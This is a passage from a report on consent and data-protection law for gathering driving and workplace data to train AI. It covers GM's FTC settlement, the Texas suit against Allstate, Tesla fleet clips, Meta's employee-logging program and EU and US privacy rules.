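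The second screen combined alerts about problems such as low tire pressure with an unrelated feature, Smart Driver, which gave customers feedback on their driving and awarded badges for good habits. A single button accepted both, so anyone who wanted the alerts also had to join Smart Driver. The screen listed the data GM would use, including location, hard braking and late-night driving, but did not mention that GM would sell it.

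The third screen, a summary of the customer's choices, listed the notifications but left out Smart Driver, so even a customer who took a printout home would not have found the mistake. According to the FTC, GM had told dealers to present Smart Driver as one of several notifications for maintaining the car.

GM sold two kinds of records. The first was the car's location, which it collected every three seconds once the driver started the car. GM first collected this data from about 500,000 vehicles for internal purposes. By 2018 its main aim was to make money from the data, and it eventually expanded the collection to about nine million vehicles. It licensed the data to Wejo and later to Jacobs, a consulting firm. With GM's approval, both companies licensed it to others for purposes such as road planning, outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

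The second kind came from Smart Driver customers and included hard braking, hard acceleration, seat belt use and speeds above 80 miles per hour. GM sold these records to LexisNexis and Verisk, which compile reports for insurers. Many customers discovered the reports only after an insurer had raised their premium or refused to cover them. One of them complained to GM: "They said nothing about reporting it to a third party."

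GM stopped selling data to the two reporting companies in March 2024 and ended Smart Driver that June. The FTC finalized its order on January 14, 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The order bans GM from giving location and driving data to such companies for five years. GM must also, with some exceptions, get express consent before collecting, using or sharing the data for 20 years, according to the FTC's announcement.

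One of those exceptions matters for AI training because it lets GM use the data without consent for research and for developing and improving its products and technology. GM must remove identifying details only if it gives the data to another company for this purpose. The order therefore requires GM to ask before it sells a record of hard braking to an advertiser, but not before its own engineers use that record to develop driving software. The order covers location, radio listening and certain driving events, but not camera video as such. Even this strict definition of consent would give GM's customers little say in whether their driving is used to train AI.

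### The phone in the driver's pocket

The screens in GM's dealerships came from the company that made the car, but Texas alleges that the insurer Allstate collected similar data through apps that most users would not expect to involve an insurer. The state sued Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity, in January 2025. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), Texas alleges that Arity paid developers millions of dollars to include its tracking software in their apps.

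According to Texas, Arity sought out apps that already used location, including Life360 and Fuel Rewards, to avoid alerting users. Someone who lets a fuel-discount app see their location to find a gas station has agreed to that use, and has no reason to think the same permission would let an insurer study their driving. The state says the software captured data every 15 seconds or less from 40 million active connections.

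Insurance Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025) reports allegations that the resulting database covered more than 45 million people, and that Allstate used it to set its own prices and sold data to other insurers. The company replied that Arity helps people get an accurate insurance price after they consent in a simple and transparent process. If so, the wording and timing of the consent request would be the most important evidence in the case.

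So far, the courts have focused on where Texas can sue. In April 2025, a Texas judge ruled that the state could not sue Allstate Corp. or Arity 875, one of the Arity companies, in Texas because they lacked sufficient ties to the state (Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025)). Texas appealed the Arity 875 decision, and the appeals judges seemed divided at a hearing on May 21, 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026)). That appeal will not settle whether the apps' users agreed to the tracking. Other Allstate and Arity companies were still defendants in December 2025, according to a court filing in Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025).

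The Texas case is also about insurance scoring, not imitation learning, which affects what people stand to lose. An insurer needs to know whose driving it is scoring and can charge that person more. A developer training a driving model doesn't need the driver's name, and the driver may never notice any effect. People are therefore less likely to find out about a bad consent screen when their data is used for AI training, because no insurer writes to them about it.

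### Do owners know what their cars send?

The FTC concluded that many GM customers did not know they had enrolled in Smart Driver. One customer in its complaint told GM that they knew the dealer had set up OnStar but "didn't even know that existed", referring to the tracking of their driving. A New York Times reporter discovered that she and her husband had joined Smart Driver through a screen that neither could recall seeing.

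These accounts come from people who had a reason to complain or investigate, so they don't show what share of owners were unaware. Mozilla's reviewers read Tesla's documents, found the privacy notice vague, and could not tell whether the request for consent was clear or confusing. They emailed Tesla several times but got no answer. Such a review can show that a notice is hard to understand, but not how many owners misunderstood it.

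Tesla claims that virtually all its customers consented to shadow mode. The rate could be that high because owners are keen to improve the software, or because they tap through the screens of a new car as quickly as GM's customers did, so the claim doesn't settle the matter either. To find out which, a researcher could ask owners what they think their car sends and compare their answers with its actual settings.

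### A 20-minute trip across the city

Even an owner who understands every setting can consent only for themselves. Suppose a Tesla owner has chosen to share exterior clips, cabin video and sound. She lends the car to her brother and stays at home while he drives two friends across the city. He brakes hard for a cyclist and swerves around a double-parked van. The car sends Tesla a 30-second exterior clip of each event, along with some cabin video and a sound recording of a passing siren.

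The two exterior clips cover one minute, or 5% of the trip. If each shows 20 different people on the street, Tesla receives images of 40 passersby.

| Person | Saw Tesla's notice? | Agreed? | Can withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Had the opportunity | Yes | Can stop future sharing |
| Brother | Probably not | No | Could change the setting on the touchscreen, if he knew about it |
| Two friends | Probably not | Only if someone asked them | Could ask the brother to turn off sharing |
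| 40 passersby | No | No | Have no practical way to do so |

Only the sister gave permission for the car's cameras, and she was not in the car. If Tesla uses the clips for imitation learning, her brother is the demonstrator, because he did the braking and steering. She could hardly agree on his behalf to have a machine copy the way he drives.

The friends are in a similar position. The microphone may have picked up their conversation along with the siren. Tesla makes the owner responsible for confirming that the occupants consent to sharing sound, so she should have warned her brother and asked him to check with his passengers. Few owners are likely to think of this when they lend a car.

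A cyclist cannot tell whether a passing Tesla has Data Sharing on. If she later asked Tesla to delete a clip of her, the company would have to find it among a huge number of clips that it says are not linked to any car. It might need to search by time and place, or by her face. Tesla might therefore have to identify her to delete the clip, when it otherwise had no need to.

In slightly different circumstances, the consequences could have fallen on the sister. If her brother had hit the van, the car would have sent Tesla a clip linked to her vehicle, whatever her settings. If the car had been a GM model enrolled in Smart Driver, his hard braking could have ended up on her insurance report, because the reporting companies matched events to a person by the vehicle's identification number.

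A carmaker could fix part of this by showing a message on the screen at the start of a trip that asks whoever is driving for consent. The brother could then refuse, or at least tell his friends about the microphone. People outside the car would still not be asked.

### Is a public road private?

One reply is that people outside the car have little reason to object. Anyone who walks down a street accepts that others will see them, and drivers watch each other constantly. A car cannot ask everyone it passes for permission. Leaving out everyone who had not agreed would remove from the data most of the pedestrians and cyclists that the software must learn to avoid. BMW argues that the people it records benefit from better emergency braking. On this view, a pedestrian who objects to the recording wants safer cars without contributing to them.

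This is a good argument for letting cars film the street to detect people, but a much weaker one for everything a company might do with the recordings. A witness sees a person once and soon forgets, while a company can keep the recording and combine it with others. In the GM case, anyone nearby could see a customer's car at each position, but nobody on the street could have seen all of them. The FTC found that one month of records exposed a customer's routine between home and work. Another customer's records were precise enough to show the car circling a hospital parking garage.

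In a 2020 court filing that the FTC quotes, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry trade group that includes GM, warned that location data could reveal a great deal about an owner's driving habits. The group cited research in which four random points in time and space were enough to identify a person with 95% accuracy.

A passerby in a single 30-second clip is much less exposed than a driver whose car reports its position every three seconds. The risk grows if a company can recognize the same person or car in many recordings. A lawsuit in California federal court accuses Motive, which sells fleet management software, of doing this with license plates. According to Law360's *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that Motive secretly used its AI software to run a surveillance network "on a massive scale". If the allegation is true,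 Motive has records of drivers who never bought anything from it but shared the road with its customers.

The safety benefit also depends on how the data is used. Pedestrians benefit if a clip helps a car learn to see them in the dark, but not if a company uses location records to plan billboards. Using the same clip to teach a car how to drive helps them only if the driving in it is worth copying. The public-road argument does not apply inside the car, where the brother's friends could reasonably expect a private conversation.

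Strangers are hard to ask for consent, but that doesn't excuse a company from clearly asking the people it can easily reach, including the car's owner and often the driver or passengers. For a cyclist caught on camera, practical protection comes from limits on how long the company keeps the clip, on attempts to identify her and on other uses of the recording.

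## Can workers refuse to have their work logged for AI training?

An employee who objects to logging on a company laptop may have to ask for an exemption or look for another job, whereas a Tesla owner who objects to fleet learning can turn off Data Sharing and keep using the car. The employer owns the laptop, chooses its software and pays the employee's salary. An employee may click "agree" only because refusing seems risky, so the click is weak evidence of what they want.

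Logging work for AI training also creates a conflict of interest. An employer that logs keystrokes to catch data theft still needs the employee, but if it uses the same log to train an AI agent, the employee may be helping to build a replacement. One worker's refusal does little to prevent this. If 99 of 100 accountants share their logs, the employer can still train an agent that does the work of all 100.

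### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their work computers. An AI researcher at the company announced the software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), in an internal memo on April 21, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta's models struggled with basic operations such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and the researcher wrote that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

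Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had described a larger goal the day before: agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them. The agents would also learn from the times employees felt they had to step in. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the company would use MCI data only to train models, not to assess performance.

When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." He told employees worried that MCI could record their Gmail that it might be best not to check personal email at work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports both replies. It also reports that Meta confirmed the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, so anyone who wanted to object had to do so while the company was deciding whom to dismiss.

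Meta's logging software asked employees for consent even though an executive had already ruled out refusal. According to heise's *After protests*, some employees repeatedly ignored the request, and others found device settings that disabled the program. Meta told employees about the logging and its purpose, but asking for their consent meant little when they were not allowed to refuse.

### What the software recorded

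MCI captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling found that the software covered more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

One employee examined MCI's log files with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. She found that Meta had added MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses and anything an employee copied and pasted. According to her analysis, which other employees replicated, MCI stored this information unencrypted. She wrote that Meta could use it to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". A Meta spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the details.

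This dispute is about what an agent could learn from the logs. Practice with dropdown menus would teach it to operate a menu, while a record of whole tasks might also teach it which option to choose and what to do afterward. Meta hasn't shown that its models learned either. But Bosworth had already said he wanted agents to do most of the work, so employees had reason to worry about their jobs even without the log analysis.

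Meta did not install MCI on computers in Europe, but it acknowledged that the software would capture emails and chats that employees outside the United States sent to American colleagues. Meta also told staff that it could not look up or delete one person's records because it had separated the data from employees' identities. This separation protects privacy but makes it harder to withdraw, as with Tesla's unlinked clips.

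Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb told Reuters that feeding a work chat into an AI model is incompatible with the purpose for which the company collected it. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that European employees' data did not fall within the tool's "primary purpose". That statement does not rule out collecting the data, which Meta had told its staff it would do.

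### The petition and the pause button

On May 12, Meta employees put up flyers in at least five American offices (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). The flyers called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urged colleagues to sign a petition. They also cited the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects workers who organize to improve their conditions (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*).

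In the *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, employees demanded that Meta stop collecting computer-use data from staff, contractors and interns for AI training. They argued that the initiative would inevitably record social security numbers and health information, and warned of "potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". They also alleged that Meta had let some executives opt out and had not produced a completed privacy review when employees asked for one. Bosworth had told staff that the project had passed a review of "the usual kind".

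More than 1,800 employees eventually signed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). That is just over 2% of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs, but many of those people worked outside the United States and did not have MCI on their computers. The number is weak evidence of how many accepted the logging, because people were signing with their names and job titles while the company was cutting staff.

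Meta made concessions in June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI division, told employees that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, after which it would resume automatically, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Employees could also apply for a full exemption if they handled sensitive material, had limited bandwidth at home or worked in the field with little access to power. Meta also said that it would summarize activities instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

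Meta's 30-minute pause option would help an employee book a doctor's appointment privately, but it did much less for an engineer who objected to training an agent on her work. She could get an exemption for a slow internet connection, but neither People Matters' *Meta adds 30-minute pause option to employee tracking programme after backlash* nor heise lists an objection to AI training as grounds for one.

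### The exposure and the suspension

Later that month, Meta discovered that employees across the company could open databases of MCI recordings. Kasriel confirmed that the company found the flaw on June 18 and that its first fix failed to secure the data, according to Outlook Business. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that an engineer issued an internal security notice on June 22 saying that 45,000 database tables had been exposed.

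The tables contained private conversations, performance data and the full text of prompts. One employee said they also included personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe). The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but Bosworth acknowledged that MCI had not met the standards in its privacy review.

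Meta then suspended the program while it investigated, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Meta's assurance about restricted access had failed within weeks. The petitioners had warned of unauthorized disclosure the month before, and most of them had no approved way to keep their work out of the databases.

MCI was still suspended in mid-September 2026, according to Business Standard. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the program returned. The suspension protects employees from further logging, but Meta has not explained what it did with the existing recordings, including those from May, or whether it trained a model on them.

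### The layoff lawsuit

Twenty-six employees whom Meta had selected for dismissal sued the company in federal court in California on July 13. They allege that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to lay off, and that these systems disproportionately selected people with disabilities or on medical, parental or family leave. The complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), lists "keystroke- and activity-monitoring data" among the systems' inputs, along with dashboards of employees' AI use and software-assisted performance rankings.

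Meta says its workforce decisions are "made by people", according to HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. The law firm Carlton Fields explains that Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs but has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

If the plaintiffs proved that the monitoring data came from MCI, Meta would have broken its promise to use the recordings only for training. But the passage that Ars Technica quotes does not name MCI, and other software on Meta's computers could have supplied activity data. Meta announced the program on April 21 and began the layoffs on May 20, so MCI could have contributed about four weeks of recordings at most.

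Four weeks could still matter to someone on leave. An employee at home with a newborn produces no keystrokes, so a score based on activity would make her look idle unless Meta corrected for the absence. The plaintiffs allege that it did not. Whatever the court decides, employees have no easy way to check whether managers use training logs to rank them. Someone might willingly share their work with an AI developer but refuse if they could lose their job because of the same log.

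### Did Meta need everyone?

Meta's main argument is that agents need real examples of how people use computers. People publish plenty of finished documents online, but rarely a record of the clicks that produced them. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024, when he ran the data company Scale AI, that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere", so developers had to produce it. Ordinary work also includes interruptions, badly named files and corrected mistakes, which a contractor performing a set task might never encounter.

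Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a second argument at a company meeting on April 30. According to WIRED, he said that models learn from watching "really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees are on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. In a recording quoted by Common Dreams, he added that thousands of strong engineers could improve Meta's coding models faster than competitors could improve theirs. He also told staff that no human was watching what they did on their computers.

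Zuckerberg's argument fits poorly with the purpose Meta first announced. A contractor can choose from a dropdown menu as well as a senior engineer can. The engineer's recordings are more useful only if Meta wants its models to learn how she solves problems, which is much closer to learning her job.

Bosworth's reply about the "work provided laptop" implies another argument, that the company may decide what runs on its own equipment. Owning the laptops is a good reason for Meta to install security software, since the company has its own data to protect. It is a weaker reason to make employees supply training data, and it does not mean that people outside the company whose emails appear on the screen have consented.

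Meta could have recorded skilled people doing real work by paying volunteers from its own staff. If 1,000 employees each agreed to record four hours a week for 50 weeks, in return for an extra $25 an hour, Meta would get 200,000 hours of recordings for $5 million. It planned to spend at least 23,000 times as much, $115 billion, on AI-related capital investment in 2026. The recordings would still be passive, because the volunteers would be doing their usual work.

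Logging only volunteers could narrow the range of behavior in the training data, because they might be unusually keen on AI or switch off the recorder whenever their work got messy. Meta could offer more money to underrepresented teams, though that would not fix every gap. During layoffs, employees might volunteer to look cooperative, unless the company kept managers from seeing who had signed up. A volunteer also cannot consent for the people who send her email. For simple skills, Meta could avoid that problem by commissioning demonstrations in which people fill in forms with invented names and addresses.

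Outsiders do not know how much data Meta needed, so they cannot be certain that volunteers would have supplied enough. But Meta has promised to make any revived program optional, which suggests that it does not consider compulsory logging essential.

### Cameras in trucks and vans

Commercial drivers face a similar problem, but their employers have a stronger safety argument for recording them. The recordings are passive because the drivers would make the same deliveries without cameras. Fleet operators buy the cameras to prevent collisions, but a supplier such as Nauto may also license the data to autonomous driving developers.

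Video of a trucker's face can teach software to recognize drowsiness, but it shows little about how to steer. Road footage and data on the truck's motion are more useful for teaching software to drive as he does. He might therefore accept a cab camera that wakes him when he nods off, but object to road footage being used to train a system that could take over his route.

The fleet operator is the supplier's customer and decides whether to install the cameras. A driver who wants to refuse therefore has to persuade an employer that expects the cameras to save it money on collisions. The supplier earns money from licensing the data, and the driver gets a share only if someone negotiates one.

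An employer could keep the drowsiness alerts but let each driver decide whether the supplier may license the recordings to AI developers. A driver could then refuse without making the truck less safe. Drivers would still need to know that the licensing exists, and they can't learn that from a sticker about a safety camera in the cab.

### Workers who wear the camera

When a worker wears a camera to produce data for robots, the recording is passive if the worker would be doing the task anyway. Suppose a clothing factory lets a robotics company film its sewing-machine operators on their normal shifts. This is passive logging, because they would sew the same shirts without the cameras. If the robotics company instead pays someone to fold laundry at home for the camera, that is a commissioned demonstration.

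Delivery work can involve both passive logging and commissioned demonstrations. A courier who wears a camera on an ordinary round produces a passive log, which may include customers' hallways. If the delivery company offers her a separate fee to film herself loading a dishwasher, that recording is a commissioned demonstration, and she can decline to make it without giving up her deliveries.

| Arrangement | Type | What happens if the worker refuses? |
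|---|---|---|
| Meta employee at launch of MCI | Passive | Meta allowed no opt-out on work laptops |
| Truck driver with fleet cameras | Passive | Depends on the employer |
| Factory worker filmed on a normal shift | Passive | Depends on the employer |
| Courier filmed on normal deliveries | Passive | Depends on whether the company requires the camera |
| Person hired to film chores at home | Commissioned | Loses the fee for that task |
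| Tesla's hired driver in Chicago | Commissioned | Cannot do the job, since recording is part of it |

Passive recording is cheap for a factory, which already pays its operators to sew and can add cameras without raising wages. The operators have little bargaining power if their supervisor hands out the cameras at the start of a shift. Someone hired for commissioned recording is at least offered a price, which they can weigh against the time and loss of privacy. Their choice still may not be free, because a person who urgently needs money may accept almost any offer. A camera at home may also film children or roommates who receive nothing.

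A fair request to record a factory worker would name the robot developer, state whether the aim is to automate the worker's own task, and offer the same shift without a camera. If the factory has no such shift, asking for consent is mostly a formality.

### Bargaining over training data

One person's refusal hardly affects what an employer can train, so workers have more influence if they refuse or negotiate together. They could agree to the recording in return for payment, a deletion date and a ban on using the logs in layoff decisions. In Germany, an elected works council has a legal say over technology that can monitor employees' behavior. According to heise, American employees have no comparable federal protection, although some states require employers to tell them about monitoring.

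Meta's program has not led to any publicly known regulatory ruling or collective agreement on using monitoring data for AI training. In late May 2026, Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called on the Irish regulator to investigate. He argued that the case concerned every employee whom such systems could replace. The California judge's order dealt with the layoffs and did not resolve the question of training data.

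Meta employees in London have begun organizing with United Tech and Allied Workers, a British union branch. One organizer told Bansal that they needed 500 members for recognition and already had a good number of sign-ups. MCI was not installed on their computers, but the organizer said invasive monitoring and the training of "questionable models" were among the reasons colleagues were now willing to join.

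More than 600 former employees of the software company Oracle signed a letter in April 2026 asking for better severance pay and longer health coverage. They claim that Oracle used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. The workers said the company told them it would accept only individual letters, so they sent those too, without result. Oracle did not respond to Bansal's request for comment.

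Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, proposes giving elected worker representatives seats on company boards, or creating other bodies through which workers can make decisions. Such representatives could ask what a logging program is for before it starts. Meta's employees had to work out the purpose of their company's program from memos, log files and a security notice.

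## What does the law require, and who owns the data?

A company in the European Union needs a legal ground to use a recording of an identifiable person, even if nobody objects. In the United States, a company can often use the recording as long as it has not misled anyone. Ownership matters little in either place. The law mostly gives people rights to see, share or delete certain data, and contracts determine who may profit from it.

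### Two permissions in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone a company could identify. Speed, distance and wear on a car's parts can count as personal data, because the vehicle identification number may link them to the driver. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, takes this position in its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to read the law.

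Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Developers of driving systems mostly choose between consent and legitimate interest. A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need consent, but it must show that it needs the data and that the rights of the people recorded do not outweigh its reasons.

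A second law narrows that choice when the data is on someone's device. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on a user's device. The EDPB treats a connected car as such a device, like a phone or a smart TV. A company can skip consent only to transmit a communication, or when it strictly needs the data to provide an online service that the user explicitly requested. When a driver asks for directions, for example, the car may send its position to provide them. Few drivers have asked a carmaker to train a neural network, so collecting data for that purpose would usually require consent.

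A carmaker that wants a clip from a customer's car therefore needs consent to take it off the car and a legal basis under the GDPR to use it afterward. According to the EDPB, consent will usually be the right basis for both steps, and a company cannot rely on legitimate interest instead of consent to take the clip off the car. The company must request consent separately from the contract to buy or lease the car, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

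The GDPR normally allows a company to reuse data for a purpose compatible with the original one, but the EDPB rules this out for data read from a car. In the EDPB's example, a company that collects readings for maintenance needs the driver's consent before passing them to an insurer to build driver profiles. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that collected braking data to schedule repairs would have to ask for consent again before using it to train a neural network to brake.

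Volkswagen objected to this approach during the consultation on the draft guidelines. It argued that the ePrivacy Directive exists to protect electronic communications and has different goals from the GDPR, so regulators should not apply a mixture of the two to cars in every case. The EDPB kept the rule. Most of the directive applies only to communications companies, but the EDPB reads Article 5(3) as covering any organization that takes information from a user's device.

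The guidelines do not cover dashcams and other cameras that film public places, because the rules differ between countries. In Germany, for example, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that continuous dashcam recording without a specific reason broke data protection law, although a court could still use the footage as evidence about a crash. The guidelines also leave employee monitoring in company cars to national labor law.

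The EDPB recommends that data which could reveal a traffic violation be processed inside the car, under the driver's control. This complicates imitation learning, because a developer that wants to exclude rolling stops from its training data has to find them first, and each one it finds on its servers may be evidence of an offense.

### Why Tesla asks customers but not pedestrians

Tesla asks customers for permission before it receives fleet-learning clips from their cars. For its validation vehicles, the marked company cars that film streets, it relies on its legitimate interest in developing driver assistance. The ePrivacy rule is a likely reason for the difference, because Tesla has to read a customer's clip from the customer's device but owns the validation vehicles.

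The contrast makes little difference to a cyclist who passes both cars. The customer's consent cannot cover her, so Tesla needs another legal basis for her image in the customer's clip, most obviously legitimate interest. A single 30-second clip may therefore depend on consent for the customer and on legitimate interest for everyone else.

For the validation vehicles, Tesla also cites its legal duty to sell safe products and the public interest in safer roads. Neither strengthens its case much, since a duty to build safe cars does not require Tesla to film a particular street. Tesla says it collects this footage solely for validation and to help its products distinguish objects. Those purposes would not obviously allow it to copy how other drivers in the footage merge or turn, as Sonmez and colleagues did with a public dataset.

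People filmed by Tesla's validation vehicles have a right to object, but Tesla warns that their rights may be limited because it does not collect the footage in a way that identifies anyone. Article 11 of the GDPR partly supports this. A company that cannot identify a person does not have to grant their request for a copy or for deletion unless they supply enough information to identify them. The cyclist, for example, could send the time, the place and a description of her jacket so that Tesla could look for the clip. Article 11 does not mention the right to object, so Tesla has weaker grounds for ignoring an objection.

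### Fleet video and the legitimate interest test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, explains how legitimate interest applies to AI. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a legitimate purpose, need the personal data to achieve it, and not override the interests of the people recorded.

The purpose must be lawful, precise and real rather than speculative. "Detecting cyclists at night" would probably qualify, while "developing AI" is too vague. The EDPB expects a company to explain what type of model it is building and what the model is for. A carmaker that mentions only lane lines and traffic lights would therefore struggle to justify using the clip to train a model to imitate the commuter's driving.

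Necessity means that the data serves the purpose and that no less intrusive method is reasonably available. A company can train a network to detect lane lines using footage of empty roads, so it does not need personal data for that task. Training a network to recognize cyclists requires pictures of them, but it rarely requires their faces, or an hour of video when ten seconds would be enough.

The outcome depends heavily on how well a less intrusive alternative has to work. In one passage, the EDPB weighs the amount of personal data a model would use against less intrusive alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a footnote, it quotes an adviser to the EU's highest court who considered it enough for an alternative to be "able to perform adequately". BMW's argument that customers' cars encounter rare situations is strong under the first standard, but under the second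 a regulator could ask whether hired drivers and simulation produce a safe enough system, even if fleet data would improve it somewhat.

The company must then weigh its purpose against the effects on the people recorded. The EDPB counts benefits to those people, which helps a carmaker that wants to detect cyclists. It also considers how revealing the data is, how many people it covers and whether they could reasonably expect the use. Location data may weigh heavily against the company. Disclosing a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean people could reasonably expect it, and cyclists have no reason to read every carmaker's policy.

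The EU's highest court expressed a similar doubt in a 2023 case against Meta, which the EDPB cites. The court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could justify Meta's processing, given its scale, its impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. Fleet learning also processes data on a large scale to improve a product, although a short clip reveals much less about a person than years of online activity.

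| Use of the clip | Does the company need it? | How does the balance look? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting cyclists | Probably, but seldom their faces | Favorable, since cyclists benefit |
| Copying the commuter | Needs the commuter's path and surroundings, though hired drivers could supply some examples | Depends on whether the company told the driver, who may not be the owner |
| Copying the driver waiting to turn | Needs that driver's path but not the license plate | Weakest, since the driver has no link to the company and would hardly expect it |

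Safeguards can improve a company's position only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests masking personal details, offering an unconditional opt-out and waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it. For instance, a carmaker could publish the streets and dates it had recorded and delete any clip that someone reported within the next month. That would give the cyclist a chance to object before a network was trained on the clip.

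Cyclist detection would probably pass the test if the carmaker kept clips short and hid identities where it could. Imitating strangers is much harder to justify, even though their paths reveal little once separated from faces and license plates. A regulator would still have to examine each case, because the opinion doesn't approve any category of training data in advance.

### The EU's proposed change

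On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal included a new GDPR article, 88c, which would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

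EU governments first rejected the article, then brought back a similar rule. Their compromise of April 15, 2026, explicitly opposed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still argued for adopting it. On October 21, the governments agreed on a common position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. That position includes the similar rule as Article 88bis.

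This is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the governments only after that. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically make it lawful to use personal data for AI, and calls this a "digital expropriation". Cornelißen points out in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. The governments also confirm that people keep their right to object.

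Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the text better, because a company that invokes legitimate interest must still weigh it against other people's rights. But noyb is right that the listed safeguards add little, since the GDPR already contains them. The article would also let companies argue in borderline cases that lawmakers specifically had AI training in mind.

The cookie rule may matter more for carmakers. The Commission wanted to move it from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR, but the governments kept it in the directive and added exceptions for purposes such as security and measuring a website's audience. Cornelißen lists no exception for AI training. If the EU adopted this version, a carmaker would still need consent to collect training clips from a customer's car. The new AI article would mainly help the carmaker with the people outside the car and with footage from its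 own vehicles.

The governments also propose a rule on pseudonymized data, in which codes replace identifying details. A developer that received such data and could not identify the people in it would no longer have to treat it as personal. That could make it easier for a dashcam network to license recordings. If the developer passed the recordings to a company that could identify the people, the GDPR would apply again. The governments otherwise kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

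### Promises and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. The FTC relies mainly on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which it used against GM. A company that promises not to use customers' recordings for AI training and then does is deceiving them. If the company makes no promise and discloses the use somewhere in its terms, the FTC has a harder case, though it can still argue that the practice is unfair.

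This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and it also makes changing those promises later risky. In February 2024, the FTC warned that a company might break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to allow AI training on data it already held. For example, a dashcam supplier that had promised to use video only for crash evidence could not safely add "and robotics research" to its policy and then train on old recordings.

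About 20 states have passed general privacy laws. Californians can ask a company what data it holds about them, have the data deleted and stop the company from selling or sharing it. But opting out of sales does not stop a carmaker from training its own software on that data. California's regulations address such uses indirectly, by requiring them to be consistent with what a person would reasonably expect. In March 2025, the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out.

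Texas and most other states with privacy laws require consent to collect or use sensitive data, including a person's precise location. Most of these laws exempt data about people acting as employees, so they give a truck driver little protection. California's law also covers workers. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires written consent before a company scans a person's face. It allows people to sue, and truck drivers have used it to sue suppliers of driver-facing cameras, including Lytx and Samsara. A company whose cameras film only the road faces much less risk of such a lawsuit.

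A California commuter who agreed to Tesla's Data Sharing can therefore ask the company for data linked to her and demand its deletion. The stranger in her clip formally has similar rights, but he can use them only if the company can identify him. Neither has a clear right to stop a company from training on data it obtained honestly.

### Blurring in China and an exception in South Korea

China has rules specifically for vehicle data. Five government bodies issued the *Several Provisions on the Management of Automobile Data Security (Trial Implementation)*, which took effect on October 1, 2021. The provisions encourage companies to process data inside the car and to have collection off at the start of every drive unless the driver has chosen otherwise.

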